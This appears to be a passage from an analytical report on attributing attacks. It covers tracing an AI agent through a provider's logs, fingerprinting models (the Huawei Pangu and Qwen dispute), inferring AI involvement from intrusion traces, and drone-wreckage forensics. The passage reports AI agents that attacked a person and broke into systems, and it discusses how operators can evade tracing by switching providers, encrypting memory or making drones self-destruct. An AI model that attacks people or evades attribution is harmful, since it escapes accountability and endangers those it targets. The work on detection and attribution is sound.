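Repeating the test would reduce false matches. If the investigators planted a new combination three times and the results were independent, the 1.5% rate would leave three or four innocent sessions per million, and the search would still find the right session about 90% of the time. The results probably wouldn't be fully independent, because a long conversation that happens to contain many of the properties is likely to match again. The detection rates may also be too optimistic for web pages and hacking exercises,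 because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more text to analyze.

### When the protocol would fail

The protocol works only if a provider keeps logs and is willing to search them. If the operator runs the model privately, no such provider exists. A foreign provider might refuse, and investigators who don't know which provider to ask have to approach all of them or identify the model first. The agent also has to remain active long enough to read the canary. Rathbun stayed active long enough, but the protocol would not work on an agent that disappears after a single attack.

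Rathbun's operator switched between several models from different providers, so no single provider saw everything the agent did. Matching the agent's activity to any one provider's records could still have identified a customer account.

The model provider's log could also have held better evidence of an order than the operator's own machine. OpenClaw does not save the exact text it assembles for the model at each step, but the provider receives that text. If the provider kept it, the log might show the operator's latest messages and the contents of SOUL.md as they stood on 11 February. The log would cover only the steps that ran on that provider's models, so it could miss an order that the agent received while using another company's model.

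Tracing responsibility is also difficult when agents act in groups. If several interchangeable agents share a harmful task, removing any one of them might not have prevented the harm, so none appears to have caused it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) calls this attribution laundering and proposes a system that would record agents' actions outside the agents' control, then rerun events without individual agents and without the whole group. The system would grade the evidence and report cause, responsibility and accountability separately. Naming the person or organisation behind the agents would require the highest grade, with independent records held by different parties supporting the causal claim. Sardianos and colleagues have designed the system but not built it. By their standard, the public evidence in the Rathbun case supports only a hypothesis, because nobody had set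 up such recording before the attack.

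## The Pangu dispute and methods of identifying a model

If investigators know which model an attacker used, they know which provider to ask for logs, or that the attacker may have run a downloaded copy without a provider. To identify a model, they look for a fingerprint, which is a measurable feature of its outputs or its weights (the billions of numbers it learns in training) that distinguishes it from other models. Researchers have developed fingerprints mainly to catch companies that copy one another's models, and an accusation against Huawei in July 2025 shows how much a fingerprint match can prove.

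### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), alleges that Huawei used upcycling, which means turning a trained model into a larger one with several specialised parts and then training it further.

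Both models are stacks of layers, and each layer has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. These are tables of weights that govern how the model relates the words of a text to one another. The group compared them in four steps:

1. For each matrix in each layer, compute the standard deviation of its weights, which measures how widely they are spread.
2. Plot these values from the first layer to the last, giving one curve for each of the four types of matrix.
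3. Rescale every curve to the same average and spread, so that only its shape matters.
4. Correlate each curve with the other model's. A result of 1 means that the shapes are identical, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The measure also showed strong similarities in known cases of copying, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one.

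Huawei denied the claim on 5 July. It said it had not made Pangu by continuing to train another company's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei replied that it had used some open-source code and had labelled it properly (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). That is a reasonable answer about the notice alone, since a company can borrow published code and still train its own weights.

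### Whether unrelated models also match

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that HonestAGI's measure tends to give high values even for models of independent origin. HonestAGI partly conceded this, acknowledging that some models may overlap in their value and output matrices, according to a copy of its project page that sweetsky123 re-uploaded in *LLM-Fingerprint*. Pangu and Qwen matched best on those two matrix types, so the lower figures for the query and key matrices are probably more informative.

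*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the measure on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. With a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of the unrelated pairs, the measure identified 75% of the related ones. It identified eight of ten upcycled models but only three of ten that had gone through long further training. If the accusation is true, Pangu would belong to both groups, since Huawei reports training it on 13 trillion tokens.

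If Pangu's score clears that threshold, the result is about 80 times as likely for an upcycled model as for an unrelated one. But 90 pairs are too few to establish an error rate of 1%. Even if none of them matched falsely, the true rate could be about 3%, which would reduce the ratio to about 24. HonestAGI also compared Pangu with eleven other models. At a false-match rate of 1%, an unrelated model would match at least one of them about 10% of the time.

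HonestAGI's evidence therefore justified suspicion but not much more. A separate analysis, *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025), gives much stronger evidence. Every language model has an embedding table, with a row of numbers for each token. Zhang took the rows for the 101,486 tokens that Pangu and Qwen share and calculated the rotation that best turns one model's rows into the other's. If one model descends from the other, this rotation should do little more than match up columns one to one. There is no reason to expect such a match between independently trained models.

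With 5,120 columns, a perfect match would score 5,120. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, while Zhang's formula implies that unrelated models of this size would practically never score above about 280. Zhang puts the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10^3,000,000. Zhang warns that this figure is too extreme because rounding errors could, at worst, halve the score, though even then it would be far above 280.

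Zhang also tested the most plausible innocent explanation, that both companies trained on similar text. Zhang trained four small models from two random starting points on two sets of data. Models with the same starting point matched even when their data differed, but models with the same data and different starting points did not. Similar training data is therefore unlikely to explain the match, and two companies are unlikely to have started from the same random numbers by accident.

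The test gives the same result whichever model came first. Zhang infers from the dates that Huawei was the copier, since Qwen2.5-14B appeared about nine months earlier. The dates are good evidence here, but they would help less with two secret military models, where either could be older or both could descend from a third.

On this evidence, Pangu Pro MoE very probably contains weights inherited from Qwen. Huawei could have tried to rebut this with copies of the model saved early in training, but press reports of its statement mention none. HonestAGI's original page disappeared from GitHub, the re-uploaded copy became read-only on 31 July 2025, and the public dispute seems to have faded without an admission. The accusers' anonymity mattered little because anyone could download both models and repeat the test. In the Claude Code espionage case, by contrast, outsiders could not check Anthropic's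 attribution.

### If investigators have the weights

Police or soldiers who seize a computer may find a model's weights on it. The simplest test is to compute a hash, a short code derived from the entire contents of a file, and compare it with the hashes of known models. With a modern hash function, a match practically proves that the files are identical. A match with a published model is little help in identifying who was using it, but a match with a private version that investigators have also found on a military server is excellent evidence of a link between the two machines. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't show that two models are unrelated.

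For altered models, investigators can compare the weights. Zeng and colleagues' method, AWM, first uses the tokens that two models share to work out which columns correspond, and then compares their query and key matrices. This takes less than 30 seconds on a graphics card. Other methods compare internal representations, the patterns of activity that the same text produces inside each model. One of these, REEF, does badly because large models trained on trillions of tokens seem to develop similar representations regardless of who made them. REEF gave some unrelated pairs of models a similarity above 95%.

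Zeng and colleagues compared several methods on the same 150 pairs, again with at most 1% false matches:

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Found after long further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | weights, after matching up columns | 100% | 100% |
| HuRef | products of weight matrices | 87% | 50% |
| HonestAGI's measure | spread of weights in each layer | 75% | 30% |
| REEF | internal representations | 30% | 20% |

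The last column rests on only ten pairs, and AWM's developers ran the comparison themselves. Compression can also weaken a match. AWM still detected the relationship between a Llama model with eight billion parameters and the version Meta had cut to one billion, but by a far narrower margin than usual.

Newer studies also find a wide gap between related and unrelated models. *SELF* (2025) reports distances below 21 for related models and above 34 for unrelated ones. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026), every modified model had a similarity of at least 0.91 to its source, while all 14 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23. Comparing internal behaviour may still be worthwhile where weights are hard to align. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how models distribute their attention over a text. It gave small Qwen models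 specialised in coding and mathematics a similarity of 0.947 to 0.987 with their source, while older comparisons of weights gave the same models scores between 0.27 and 0.84.

A clean separation on a few dozen pairs is not enough to estimate how often a method would wrongly match unrelated models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* addresses this with a test whose result behaves like a p-value. For 141 unrelated pairs, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so an investigator who accepts only results below 0.01 should wrongly match about 1% of unrelated models, though 141 pairs are too few to confirm error rates much below that. For related pairs, the result was almost zero, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. The test can also show which parts of two models are related, which would help if an operator had combined parts from several sources.

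### If investigators can ask questions

Sometimes investigators can send a model messages but cannot see its weights. For example, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh answered comments on GitHub, so anyone could have asked it questions.

The tool LLMmap sends a model a few chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models, using differences in wording, refusals and self-descriptions. Its developers reported that eight questions were enough to identify 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. A tool like this can only identify models it has samples of, and may give the name of the most similar one when the model is not among them.

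Statistical provenance tests check whether an unknown system is running a particular suspected model. Investigators send the same prompts many times to the system and to a reference copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied such a test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the system isn't running the suspected model, because the same model can behave differently depending on who runs it and how.

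A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. If the answer is a random string of eight hexadecimal digits, a model not trained on it would produce it by chance about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Zhang describes a similar case, in which a model called Llama3-V was exposed as a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM because it could read rare ancient Chinese characters as MiniCPM did. Planted fingerprints would be most useful for tracing stolen models. A state that wants to deny an attack has no reason to reveal the secret questions for its own model, and someone who knew them could frame that state by training another model to give the same answers.

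Zeng and colleagues warn that methods based on questions are often fragile, since further training or even different standing instructions can disrupt them. An attacking agent is even harder to identify this way because its harness gives it long instructions that investigators have not seen, and it may ignore questions unrelated to its task. Laboratory accuracy is therefore probably the most investigators could achieve with a live agent.

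### If investigators have only traces

Most victims have only the commands and files an attacker left behind, so they must establish that an AI was acting before they can identify which one. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, tries to show that an AI was acting in an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026.

The intruder broke into an internet-connected marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running Python code, and took two cloud credentials from it. About an hour later, the intruder used them to obtain a key to another server, opened eight short sessions there, which took 113 seconds, and copied an internal database. Clark concludes that an AI agent was choosing the commands as it went along, rather than a person at a keyboard or a prewritten script.

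Clark rightly says that speed doesn't distinguish an agent from a script, but it doesn't rule out a person either. Clark describes a "sub-second" pace, but the published commands are 8 to 22 seconds apart, and a person could paste in prepared blocks at that rate. The sessions came from six network addresses, but the intruder used a service that automatically spreads connections over many addresses, so this would look the same whoever was in control. Clark's case therefore depends on four other signs.

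The intruder requested a list of the database's tables and, eight seconds later, began copying six of them, with names such as "credential", "flow" and "message". Clark thinks an agent guessed these names from its general knowledge, because they resemble the table names in Langflow, the AI tool that the Zhuhai agent tried to exploit, but include "credential", which Langflow doesn't have. But the intruder may have simply read the names from the list. Choosing the interesting tables from an unfamiliar list that quickly still fits an agent well, though a script that searches for certain words could do it too.

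One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". People rarely write this in a finished script, but language models often write out their next step. The comment is perhaps the best of the four signs that a model wrote the commands, though the model could have written them the day before they ran. It is very weak evidence of nationality, since a model may write Chinese because of its training or its user's language, and anyone can add a comment to mislead investigators.

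The commands printed dividing lines between results, limited how much text came back and mostly hid error messages. Clark lists five such habits and argues that together they clearly point to AI. They are strong evidence that software was going to read the results, but weaker evidence that the software was a language model. They shouldn't count as five separate clues, because a programmer who wanted tidy output might adopt all of them together.

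The intruder read a password in one file and used it in later commands. It also listed the available secrets and chose one to retrieve about 20 seconds later. This is good evidence against a fixed script, though Clark acknowledges that a more elaborate script could do the same.

Together, the signs make it likely that a language model wrote the commands. It is somewhat less likely that the model was choosing them during the intrusion. Clark calls the agent's role "unmistakable", which is too strong. The most convincing sign of an AI in the Hugging Face intrusion was that the intruder invented a way around an obstacle, and the commands published in the Sysdig case do not show this. OpenAI's records later confirmed that an AI was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, but nobody has published an equivalent record for the Sysdig case.

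The timing is also consistent with a person's involvement. According to Clark's summary, the whole attack took under an hour, with a four-minute gap before the intruder first used the stolen credentials. The report's own timeline shows a gap of 62 minutes and a total of almost 69. In 62 minutes, someone could have reviewed the credentials and instructed an agent to use them. Clark claims only that an agent ran the later stage, so the longer gap does not contradict the main conclusion, but it is relevant to whether a person directed the theft.

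Traces like these reveal even less about which model was acting. Analysts of human attackers look for recurring code, familiar typing errors and the same commands in the same order. Clark expects such signs to become less useful, because an agent writes new commands for each target. If code does recur, it may be because two unconnected attackers use the same model. Mistakes might be more promising evidence. If an agent relies on a table or function that does not exist, investigators could put several candidate models in the same situation and see which ones repeat the mistake. They would need many such mistakes, since models trained on similar text probably make some of the same ones.

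Sysdig's report does not name a model or an operator. The Hacker News (2026) describes the attacker simply as "unknown".

### From a model to an operator

Suppose investigators match an attack to an open-weight model with 10,000 users, and the match has a 95% chance of being right. If nothing else distinguishes the users, each has a probability of 0.95 ÷ 10,000, or about 1 in 10,500, of being the operator. Even a perfect test would raise this only to 1 in 10,000, because all 10,000 users would still be candidates.

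Investigators need other evidence to pick out the attacker from among a model's users. If the model has 10,000 users and a clue such as the attacker's working hours fits one in 100 of them, about 100 candidates remain. A second, independent clue that is equally rare would leave about one. But nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded an open model, so investigators usually have to find a suspect another way and then check whether the model evidence is consistent with that suspect.

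Most of the matches from a test that is 95% accurate can be wrong if few attacks used the model it detects. If 100 of 10,000 attacks used the model, a test that recognises 95% of those and wrongly matches 5% of the others would produce 95 correct matches and 495 false ones. Only about 16% of its matches would be right. Investigators therefore need to know how common a model is among attackers before they can interpret a match.

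A model that only one military uses would be a far better clue, because a reliable match would point to that military or to someone who had stolen the model's weights. But investigators would need a known sample to compare with, much as nuclear investigators need reference libraries of known material, and a military has strong reasons not to provide one. A victim state might have to capture or steal a copy of its rival's model, or collect enough traces from earlier attacks to recognise the same model.

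## Drones recovered in Saudi Arabia, Libya and Ukraine

When a drone fails to explode, the victim can recover the attacker's computer. Victims of a network attack rarely have that chance, because the model that attacked them usually runs on a server elsewhere. Drone wreckage is therefore a good test of how much investigators can learn from hardware. In Saudi Arabia in 2019, investigators used wreckage to find out which country was behind an attack. In Libya and Ukraine, the main question was whether the weapon had chosen its own target.

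### The attack on Abqaiq and Khurais

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais and temporarily halved the country's oil production. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that Iran supports, claimed responsibility, and Iran denied involvement. Saudi Arabia counted at least 18 drones and seven missiles, and said three of the missiles fell short.

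Within a week of the attack on Saudi oil facilities, Saudi and American officials blamed Iran but were vague about what it had done. A Saudi military spokesman called the attack "unquestionably sponsored by Iran" but admitted that investigators did not yet know where it was launched from (The Iran Primer). A Pentagon spokesman considered Iran "in some way responsible" and left open whether it had attacked directly or through a proxy (Cronk, *Pentagon Officials Discuss Attack on Saudi Oil Facilities*, 2019). The State Department was firmer, and when reporters asked about the difference, the Pentagon spokesman said he didn't want to get ahead of the Saudi investigation (Defense One, *Pentagon, Pompeo Diverge on Saudi-Oil Attacks*, 2019).

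### Tracing the parts

UN Secretariat officials examined the wreckage in Riyadh in September and November 2019. They were working under Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and restricted Iran's arms exports. They therefore examined whether Iran had supplied the weapons and did not investigate who had fired them.

Their first findings appeared on 10 December, 87 days after the attack, in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2019). The number of impact points did not match the Houthis' account and was closer to the Saudi figures. This counts against the Houthis' claim of responsibility, since the attacker should have known how many weapons it fired, although it might have had reasons to misstate the number.

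To find out who had built the weapons, the examiners identified the makers of individual parts and asked those companies where they had sold the parts. One company recognised two parts from the missiles' jet engines. It had put these parts into its own engines, which it exported in 2010 and 2011, but it had not made the engines in the wreckage, two of which carried manufacturing dates from 2019. Somebody had apparently reused old parts in new engines, so an investigator who only traced the parts to their first buyer could have blamed the wrong country. The drones' flowmeters had gone to two countries in July 2017, and the Secretariat could not tell whether anyone had passed them on.

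A gyroscope, a sensor that helps a drone stay level, was a better clue. The same model was in an Iranian drone reportedly recovered in Afghanistan in 2016. But the Secretariat did not know who made the gyroscope, so it could not rule out that several countries had bought it. It concluded that it was "unable to independently corroborate" that the weapons were Iranian.

Six months later it had changed its mind. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020), the next report in the series, assessed the missiles and drones, or at least parts of them, as "of Iranian origin". These were the main findings behind the change:

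| Part | Link to Iran |
|---|---|
| Missile fuel pressure sensors | the maker had exported them to its distributor in Iran in March 2018 |
| Missile body | rear sections from the attacks matched front sections that the US had seized at sea in November 2019, down to reference numbers and project labels |
| Missile navigation module | the seized modules carried markings in Farsi |
| Missile jet engine | resembled one that Iran had exhibited in August 2016 |
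| Drone engine | resembled one that Iran had exhibited in May 2014 |
| Drone ignition coil | someone had exported it to Iran in 2016 |

The pressure sensors are the most convincing evidence because the information about them came from the manufacturer's sales records and did not depend on Saudi Arabia or the United States. Iran replied that the government did not monitor exports of such sensors, which is not a denial that they reached Iran. The match between the missile sections is also strong evidence, but the United States supplied one side of the comparison and had already accused Iran. According to Crisis Group, Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, claimed that Washington had "coerced the Secretariat" into relying on forged documents. Someone could have forged matching labels on two sets of wreckage, but that would not explain the sensors.

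The case is weaker for the drones than for the missiles. The ignition coil came from an earlier attack, on an oil facility at Afif in May 2019. It is relevant to Abqaiq only because the attackers used a similar type of drone in both places.

Many of these comparisons required a known Iranian weapon. *Expediting Evidence of Iranian Attacks* (Michetti, 2020) describes how US officials showed the Security Council an engine and a gyroscope identical to those in known Iranian systems. Iran had itself provided some of the known examples by displaying its engines and missiles at arms exhibitions. Investigators of an AI attack can't count on similar displays, since a military cyber command is unlikely to show its AI agents publicly.

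### From the manufacturer to the launch

An Iranian missile contains the same parts whether Iranian soldiers or Houthi fighters launch it, so the parts have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of which group did. The Secretariat found that a similar type of missile had hit Abha airport in June 2019, in an attack that the Houthis had claimed. Possession of the weapon therefore did not distinguish Iran from its allies.

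Investigators used range and direction instead. The United Nations (2020) Panel of Experts on Yemen found in January that the Houthis were "unlikely to be responsible", because the weapons could not have reached their targets from Houthi territory. US analysts had estimated a maximum range of 900 km for the drones and 700 km for the missiles. According to the Washington Institute, the panel put the distance from Houthi territory at 1,200 km for Abqaiq and 1,000 km for Khurais, but the true figures were probably closer to 1,000 km and 900 km.

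To cover these shorter distances, the missiles that hit Khurais would have needed about 29% more range than the Americans estimated, but the drones that hit Abqaiq would have needed only about 11% more. An estimate based on wreckage could easily be off by 11%, so range alone does not rule out Yemen as the drones' launch site.

The direction of approach strengthens the case against a launch from Yemen, which lies to the south. The panel found that the weapons had come from the north-northwest at Abqaiq and from the north-northeast at Khurais. Direction alone would not prove much either, because anyone can program a drone to fly past its target and turn round, but a drone from Yemen would not have had the fuel for that detour. US investigators also determined that one drone had passed a point about 200 km northwest of the attack site. The Japan Times (2019) reports that they combined this finding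 with the range estimate to infer "with high likelihood" a launch from the north.

A launch from the north could have come from Iran or from Iraq, where Iran-backed militias operate. According to Arab News' *US investigation into Saudi Aramco attack says strikes came from north*, the US report acknowledged that nothing in the recovered weapons "definitively reveals an attack origin". Yet The National's *US report on Saudi Aramco attack shows strikes came from north* quotes Brian Hook, the US envoy for Iran, as saying that there were "no plausible alternatives to Iranian responsibility". Hook's claim is defensible if "responsibility" includes supplying a proxy with weapons, but it goes further than the report if it means that Iran launched them.

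The finding about the Houthis appears in two versions, one more certain than the other. The panel's published summary says "unlikely", but Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah (2020), quotes the report as saying that they "did not launch the attacks". On the ODNI scale, "unlikely" means a 20–45% chance. The UN does not use that scale, but a government deciding whether to retaliate would want to know which wording the experts meant.

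The wreckage might have contained more of the route than a point 200 km from the target. Michigan Public's *What we know about the attack on Saudi oil facilities* (2019) notes that examiners had recovered 93 sets of coordinates from Houthi drone boats in 2016, and that they might be able to extract the routes of the Abqaiq drones in the same way. A complete route would have settled where the drones were launched.

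### Who ordered it

There is even less evidence of an order. Pentagon officials told NPR that they had images of Iranian forces inside Iran preparing for a strike before the attack, but the US had not released any of them at the time. If genuine, the images would be much stronger evidence of a state decision than any recovered component, and under the rule in Article 4 it would then hardly matter legally which officer gave the order. If a militia launched the weapons, investigators would have to show how much control Iran had over it.

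No UN body publicly said who had ordered the launch. The Secretariat had confined itself to arms transfers, and The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report* notes that the Yemen panel stopped short of blaming Iran. Nearly nine months of work produced a well-supported finding about who had built the weapons and a fairly well-supported finding that they had not come from Yemen.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Abqaiq investigators assumed that people had chosen the targets. A UN report of March 2021 raised the possibility that people no longer always did. It alleged that a Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. According to Kallenborn, Ismail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology.

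The UN's wording leaves it unclear whether the drone or an operator selected the soldiers. "Hunted down" suggests that the drone searched for them, but "remotely engaged" could equally describe an operator who watched the drone's video and steered it into them.

Wreckage could show that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, which was not in dispute, but not whether it was operating autonomously. Kallenborn points out that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely. An examiner would find the same motors, camera and radio whichever setting the operator had chosen. Demir's admission about Turkish technology concerns the capabilities of such drones, so it doesn't show what any particular drone did either.

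The drone's own record of that flight could have helped, if it kept one and the record survived the explosion. So could a recording of radio traffic showing whether an operator was sending commands when the drone attacked. Without either, the wreckage is consistent with both the allegation and the denial, and it seems wrong to cite the case as an established instance of a machine choosing to attack people.

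### How examiners take a drone apart

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have lost huge numbers of drones, and many come down mostly intact. Examiners can usually identify a drone's type from the outside. When a drone crashed near the Independence Monument in Kyiv on 16 March 2026, analysts recognised it the same day as a Russian Lancet from its X-shaped tail and the markings on a wing, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Lancet downed in central Kyiv likely equipped with AI* (2026).

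The same analysts thought it "highly probable" that the Lancet had used AI to navigate and find targets, although the examination was still going on. This judgement deserves much less confidence than the identification, because a drone's tail does not show how it chose its target. United24 Media's *Russian AI-controlled Lancet drone reportedly reaches Kyiv’s city center* adds that investigators could not yet say whether the monument was the drone's intended target.

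To learn that, examiners have to open the drone. They look first for antennas and a radio receiver, then for cameras and a processor capable of analysing images. If the memory has survived and they can read it, it may contain maps or pictures of the terrain, flight logs, altitude data, video and the software itself. (An examiner who recovers the software can also try to identify its model with the methods that researchers used on Pangu.)

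A good flight log would be particularly valuable. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) says it could record when the sensors agreed, the probability the system assigned to each identification, the basis for that identification, and whether it changed before the attack. The log could show, for example, that a drone's identification of its target had wavered between a lorry and a bus before the drone dived. It would not show whether the sensor readings were accurate. If an enemy had been feeding the drone false signals, the log could look normal even though the decision was wrong.

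Tracing the parts is usually the slowest job. Conflict Armament Research, which investigates the origins of weapons from war zones, identifies a drone's physical components and works back to their source. How long this takes depends largely on how many companies handled a part, whether they kept records and whether they reply, and the Abqaiq case shows that it can easily take months. A part's date of manufacture is often quicker to find than the route it took. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and machine vision, in a Russian S-71M missile. Its markings dated it to March 2025, after sweeping Western export restrictions had come into force. Nvidia says that resellers offer these modules widely and that it cannot follow each one, so investigators may be unable to trace a module beyond the reseller.

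Wartime conditions also weaken the evidence. Wells (2025), in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, writes that soldiers may have only five to ten minutes at a site while also having to protect themselves. They may fail to photograph where an object lay or record who handled it, and armies tend to classify whatever they collect. A court may then refuse to rely on a circuit board even if nobody has tampered with it.

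### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian investigators say that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times made the case widely known seven weeks later.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian model. Ukraine had been warning about a new version for days. On 1 July, InternetUA's *"Це поганий знак": "Флеш" виявив нову модифікацію російського дрона "Молнія"* (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had confirmed an attack by a Molniya that had no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. Beskrestnov said examiners had earlier found the same arrangement in another Russian drone, the V2U. Two days later he said Russia was using the autonomous version on a large scale at Zaporizhzhia, and 24 Канал's *Россияне начали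 массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) added that drone detectors did not work on it.

These warnings make the later account more credible, because nobody could have invented them to explain deaths that had not happened yet.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that Ukrainian officials and experts gave the newspaper:

- The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
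- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- The drones contained Jetson Orin computers.
- The memory was not encrypted, and it held images of the terrain that the drone could use to stay on course.
- The code showed what kinds of targets the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

Most of this list would also fit a drone that flies to a point chosen before launch and explodes there. Such a drone can navigate by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground, so it would need a camera, a computer and terrain images but could do without antennas and radio signals. Only the last item, the code for recognising targets, distinguishes a drone that selects its own target from one that flies to a fixed point.

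Suppose an investigator considers these two explanations equally likely, and that every drone that selects its own targets would contain such code, but only one in ten fixed-point drones would, perhaps because engineers were testing it. Finding the code then raises the probability that the drone selected its own target from 50% to about 91%. If there is also a 20% chance that officials would report such code when it was not there, by mistake or as propaganda, the probability falls to about 78%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much it can matter whether someone other than the officials can read the code.

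The independent checks covered only the hardware. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the Nvidia module in each, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that it was a Jetson Orin. This establishes that the hardware was real, but the module is the least informative item on the list because drones with human operators may carry one too. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Her comment is an informed opinion about the significance of the findings, but it does not independently verify the analysis of the code.

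It is also unclear how much evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza notes that its wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. Meduza's summary suggests that examiners read the computer of the drone that struck the city, whereas The Insider says the computers were in the wreckage of other drones. If the readable memory came from a drone that failed to explode, investigators know how that type of drone works and are inferring that the fatal one worked the same way. That inference is reasonable for drones that flew in one group, though Russia could have been testing different software in them.

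The drone's behaviour adds little evidence. According to The Insider, examiners believe it was heading for propane tanks but failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. A drone flying to a fixed point at the station could have hit the same building.

On the public evidence, Russia was probably using Molniyas that could choose their own final target, though it is somewhat less certain that this one did so. Ukraine could strengthen the case considerably by copying the drone's memory, publishing a hash of the copy and giving the copy to a laboratory in a country outside the war. The laboratory could then run the software on a Jetson Orin, feed it video of an approach to a petrol station and see whether it picked out the tanks. This would be much easier than re-running the Claude incidents, because Ukraine already has the whole system in one box.

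### Testing Kallenborn's rules

Kallenborn's four rules for recognising an autonomous weapon draw on *Sherlock Drone*, an article on drone forensics that he wrote with Marcel Plichta for the RUSI Journal. A drone very probably acted autonomously if it cannot receive commands, and very probably could not have done so if it has no specialised AI chip. Reactions faster than a person's and coordination among hundreds of drones both suggest autonomy.

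The rule about the receiver is sound if "autonomous" means only that nobody was steering. It does not show that the drone chose its target, as the alternative explanation for the Zaporizhzhia drones illustrates. The GPS-guided drones at Abqaiq could likewise have flown to coordinates people had entered beforehand. Examiners also have to check for control links other than radio. Pilots steer some drones in Ukraine through a long fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone, so these drones need no control antenna and give off no radio signals.

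Finding a receiver in a drone does not prove that an operator chose its target. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* quotes the analyst George Barros as saying that Ukraine's Hornet drone can select its own target even without a connection. Such a drone may make the final choice alone even if it has a working radio and an operator.

The rule about the chip is weaker than Kallenborn suggests. He notes that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot at people automatically. An ordinary processor can run a crude system that attacks anything that moves. The absence of the chip is good evidence that a drone could not tell a propane tank from a car, but the drone may still have been able to attack without human control.

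A chip found in a drone may be there only for guidance. Software on many drones locks onto a target that a pilot has already picked and guides the drone through the last stretch, when jamming often cuts the radio link. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, such software can recognise and lock onto a target from about 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions.

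Lock-on also complicates the rule about speed. A drone that follows a swerving car faster than any pilot could is reacting autonomously, but a person may have picked the car. Investigators would need to know how quickly the drone *selected* its target after the target came into view. They could measure this only if a sensor was recording the right place at the right moment, which may be realistic around an air base but is unlikely at a petrol station. A slow reaction doesn't prove that a person chose the target, because an autonomous drone may circle for several minutes before it attacks.

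Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a reason for caution about the rule on numbers. On 1 June 2025, about 100 small drones attacked Russian air bases across several time zones. The Lieber Institute writes that each drone reportedly had its own pilot, though an investigator might well have inferred machine coordination from the scale of the attack. Kallenborn has "hundreds" of drones in mind, and 100 is at the edge of that. But the threshold depends on how many pilots a country can train and connect, and Ukraine and Russia can probably manage more than most. The rule is also of little use for attacks like the one at Zaporizhzhia, where the drones came in groups of about six.

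Kallenborn concedes that many drones flying preset GPS routes can look coordinated. Adaptation is therefore a better sign of coordination than the number of drones. If one drone falls and another immediately changes course to take over its target, a preset route can't explain the change, although a very well-organised team of pilots might.

An attacker can interfere with this evidence by encrypting the drone's memory, making the drone destroy itself, or building a weapon that switches between remote and autonomous modes:

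| Sign | Encryption | Self-destruction | Switch between modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No receiver | no effect, since examiners can see the parts | may destroy the parts | does not arise, since the drone has no remote mode |
| No AI chip | no effect | may destroy the parts | little effect, unless an ordinary processor can run the autonomous mode |
| Very fast reactions | hides the drone's log but not outside recordings | destroys the log but not outside recordings | little effect, since behaviour reflects the mode in use |
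| Coordination in large numbers | hides the logs but not outside recordings | destroys the logs but not outside recordings | little effect, since behaviour reflects the mode in use |

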